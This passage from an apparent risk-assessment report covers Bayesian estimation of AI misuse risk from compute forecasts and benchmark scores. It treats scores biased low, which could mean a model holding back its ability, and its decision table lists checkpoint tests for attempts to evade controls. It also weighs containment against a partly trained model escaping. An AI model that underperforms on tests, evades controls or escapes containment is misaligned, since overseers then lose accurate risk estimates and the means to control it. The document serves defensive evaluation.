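The final score raises the central estimate from 2% to 7%. The top of the range hardly moves, but the bottom rises tenfold, because the score makes it very unlikely that the model is too weak to cause harm. Testing the checkpoint halfway through the run would have provided most of this information.

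A model that multiplies p by the number of attempts and the harm per success should use the average p. Before training, the average is 4%, so an analyst who used the central estimate of 2% would underestimate the expected number of successful attacks by about half, even if the prior were exactly right.

These ranges treat a and b as known. If b could instead be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, with p still 2% at C = 150, then p could range from 4% to 12% even if the analyst knew that C was exactly 156.4. That range is almost as wide as the one in the table. Beyond this point, evidence about the harmful task is worth more than further benchmark scores.

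### Where the combined index fails

The prior is misleading for models unlike those in its data. The distilled student in the running example used 10^24 FLOP for its own training, so the prior puts it at 130, but it scored 145. With the same standard deviations, the posterior mean is 142. If the score was right, the prior has wrongly lowered the estimated success probability from 0.7% to 0.4%.

A 15-point gap between the score and the forecast is a warning. Scores should differ from the forecast with a standard deviation of √(36 + 9), or 6.7 points, so an ordinary model would score at least 15 points too high only about once in 80 cases. The analyst should therefore find out whether the model learned from a teacher before averaging the score with the forecast. If the developer won't disclose this, the analyst can limit the error by widening the prior. Doubling s to 12 gives a posterior mean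 of 144.

The formula allows only for random error, so it doesn't correct scores that are biased low. If the tests had scored the new model 5 points too low, the central p would have been 3% instead of 7%, with the same standard deviation. A very large shortfall would stand out against the prior, but one of less than about 13 points would look like ordinary inefficiency. When a score is below the forecast, evaluators should therefore try harder to draw out the model's ability before they accept the score.

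The posterior also applies only to the inference budget used in the tests. The exchange rates between training and inference compute suggested that a tenfold larger budget adds 5 to 10 points. If so, users who can afford that budget would raise the central estimate of p from 7% to between 17% and 35% after release.

### Which index is available at each decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. A risk model needs two more decision points, because risk can also change during training and after release.

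| Decision | Index available | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Planned compute, date and developer, with results from smaller runs | Choose security and containment for the upper end of the prior |
| Continue training | Loss so far and checkpoint scores | Update the forecast, and test separately for attempts to evade controls |
| Use the model internally | First scores of the finished model | Estimate risk with the tools and budget that staff will use |
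| Release the model | Full capability score and tests for each hazard | Estimate risk with the access and budget that outside users will have |
| Raise the inference budget | Scores at the new budget, or a forecast from cheaper runs | Repeat the estimate, since training compute adds nothing new |

Some safeguards have to be ready before anyone can measure the capability that requires them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a model that reaches a High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, but one that reaches a Critical threshold needs them during development. A developer that waits until training ends to measure capability could train past the Critical threshold without those safeguards.

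Suppose a developer's strictest safeguards apply from C = 160, where p is 13%. Before training, the prior gives the model in the running example a 5% chance of exceeding that level. Whether 5% justifies stronger containment depends on how much harm a partly trained model could do if it got out. After the final test, the chance is 9%, although the central estimate is still below 160.

A developer can also train and test models at a smaller scale before committing to a large run. In August 2026, OpenAI did this while keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The smaller runs let the company check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. They reveal less about abilities that appear only at full scale, so the developer would still need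 to test checkpoints during the large run.

### When to re-estimate the link to risk

The two links in the combined index need updating at different times. Each new model with a known compute total and a reliable score is evidence of how compute relates to capability, so an analyst can update α, γ and d after its release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly proposes that regulators revise legal thresholds when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models.

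The link from capability to risk is more expensive to estimate, because the evidence comes from expert workshops, trials with people and realistic attack simulations. An analyst should re-estimate a and b when the scale of the capability index changes or testers change the harness or token budget. The analyst should also re-estimate them for a new kind of model, such as one trained mainly on a stronger model's answers, because the same score may correspond to a different risk. The same applies to a model that scores well above all those used to fit the curve, because the curve is an extrapolation at that score.

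The constant a can also change while every model stays the same. While testing its containment, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions. Attacks that relied on the flaw will fail against systems that install the update, however capable the attacker's model is. If such improvements halved the odds of success, a would fall by 0.69, enough to offset a 3.5-point gain in C. At 13 points a year, the best models gain that much in about three months. Attackers can raise a by sharing better tools, so the analyst needs to track changes in attack and defence as well as new models.
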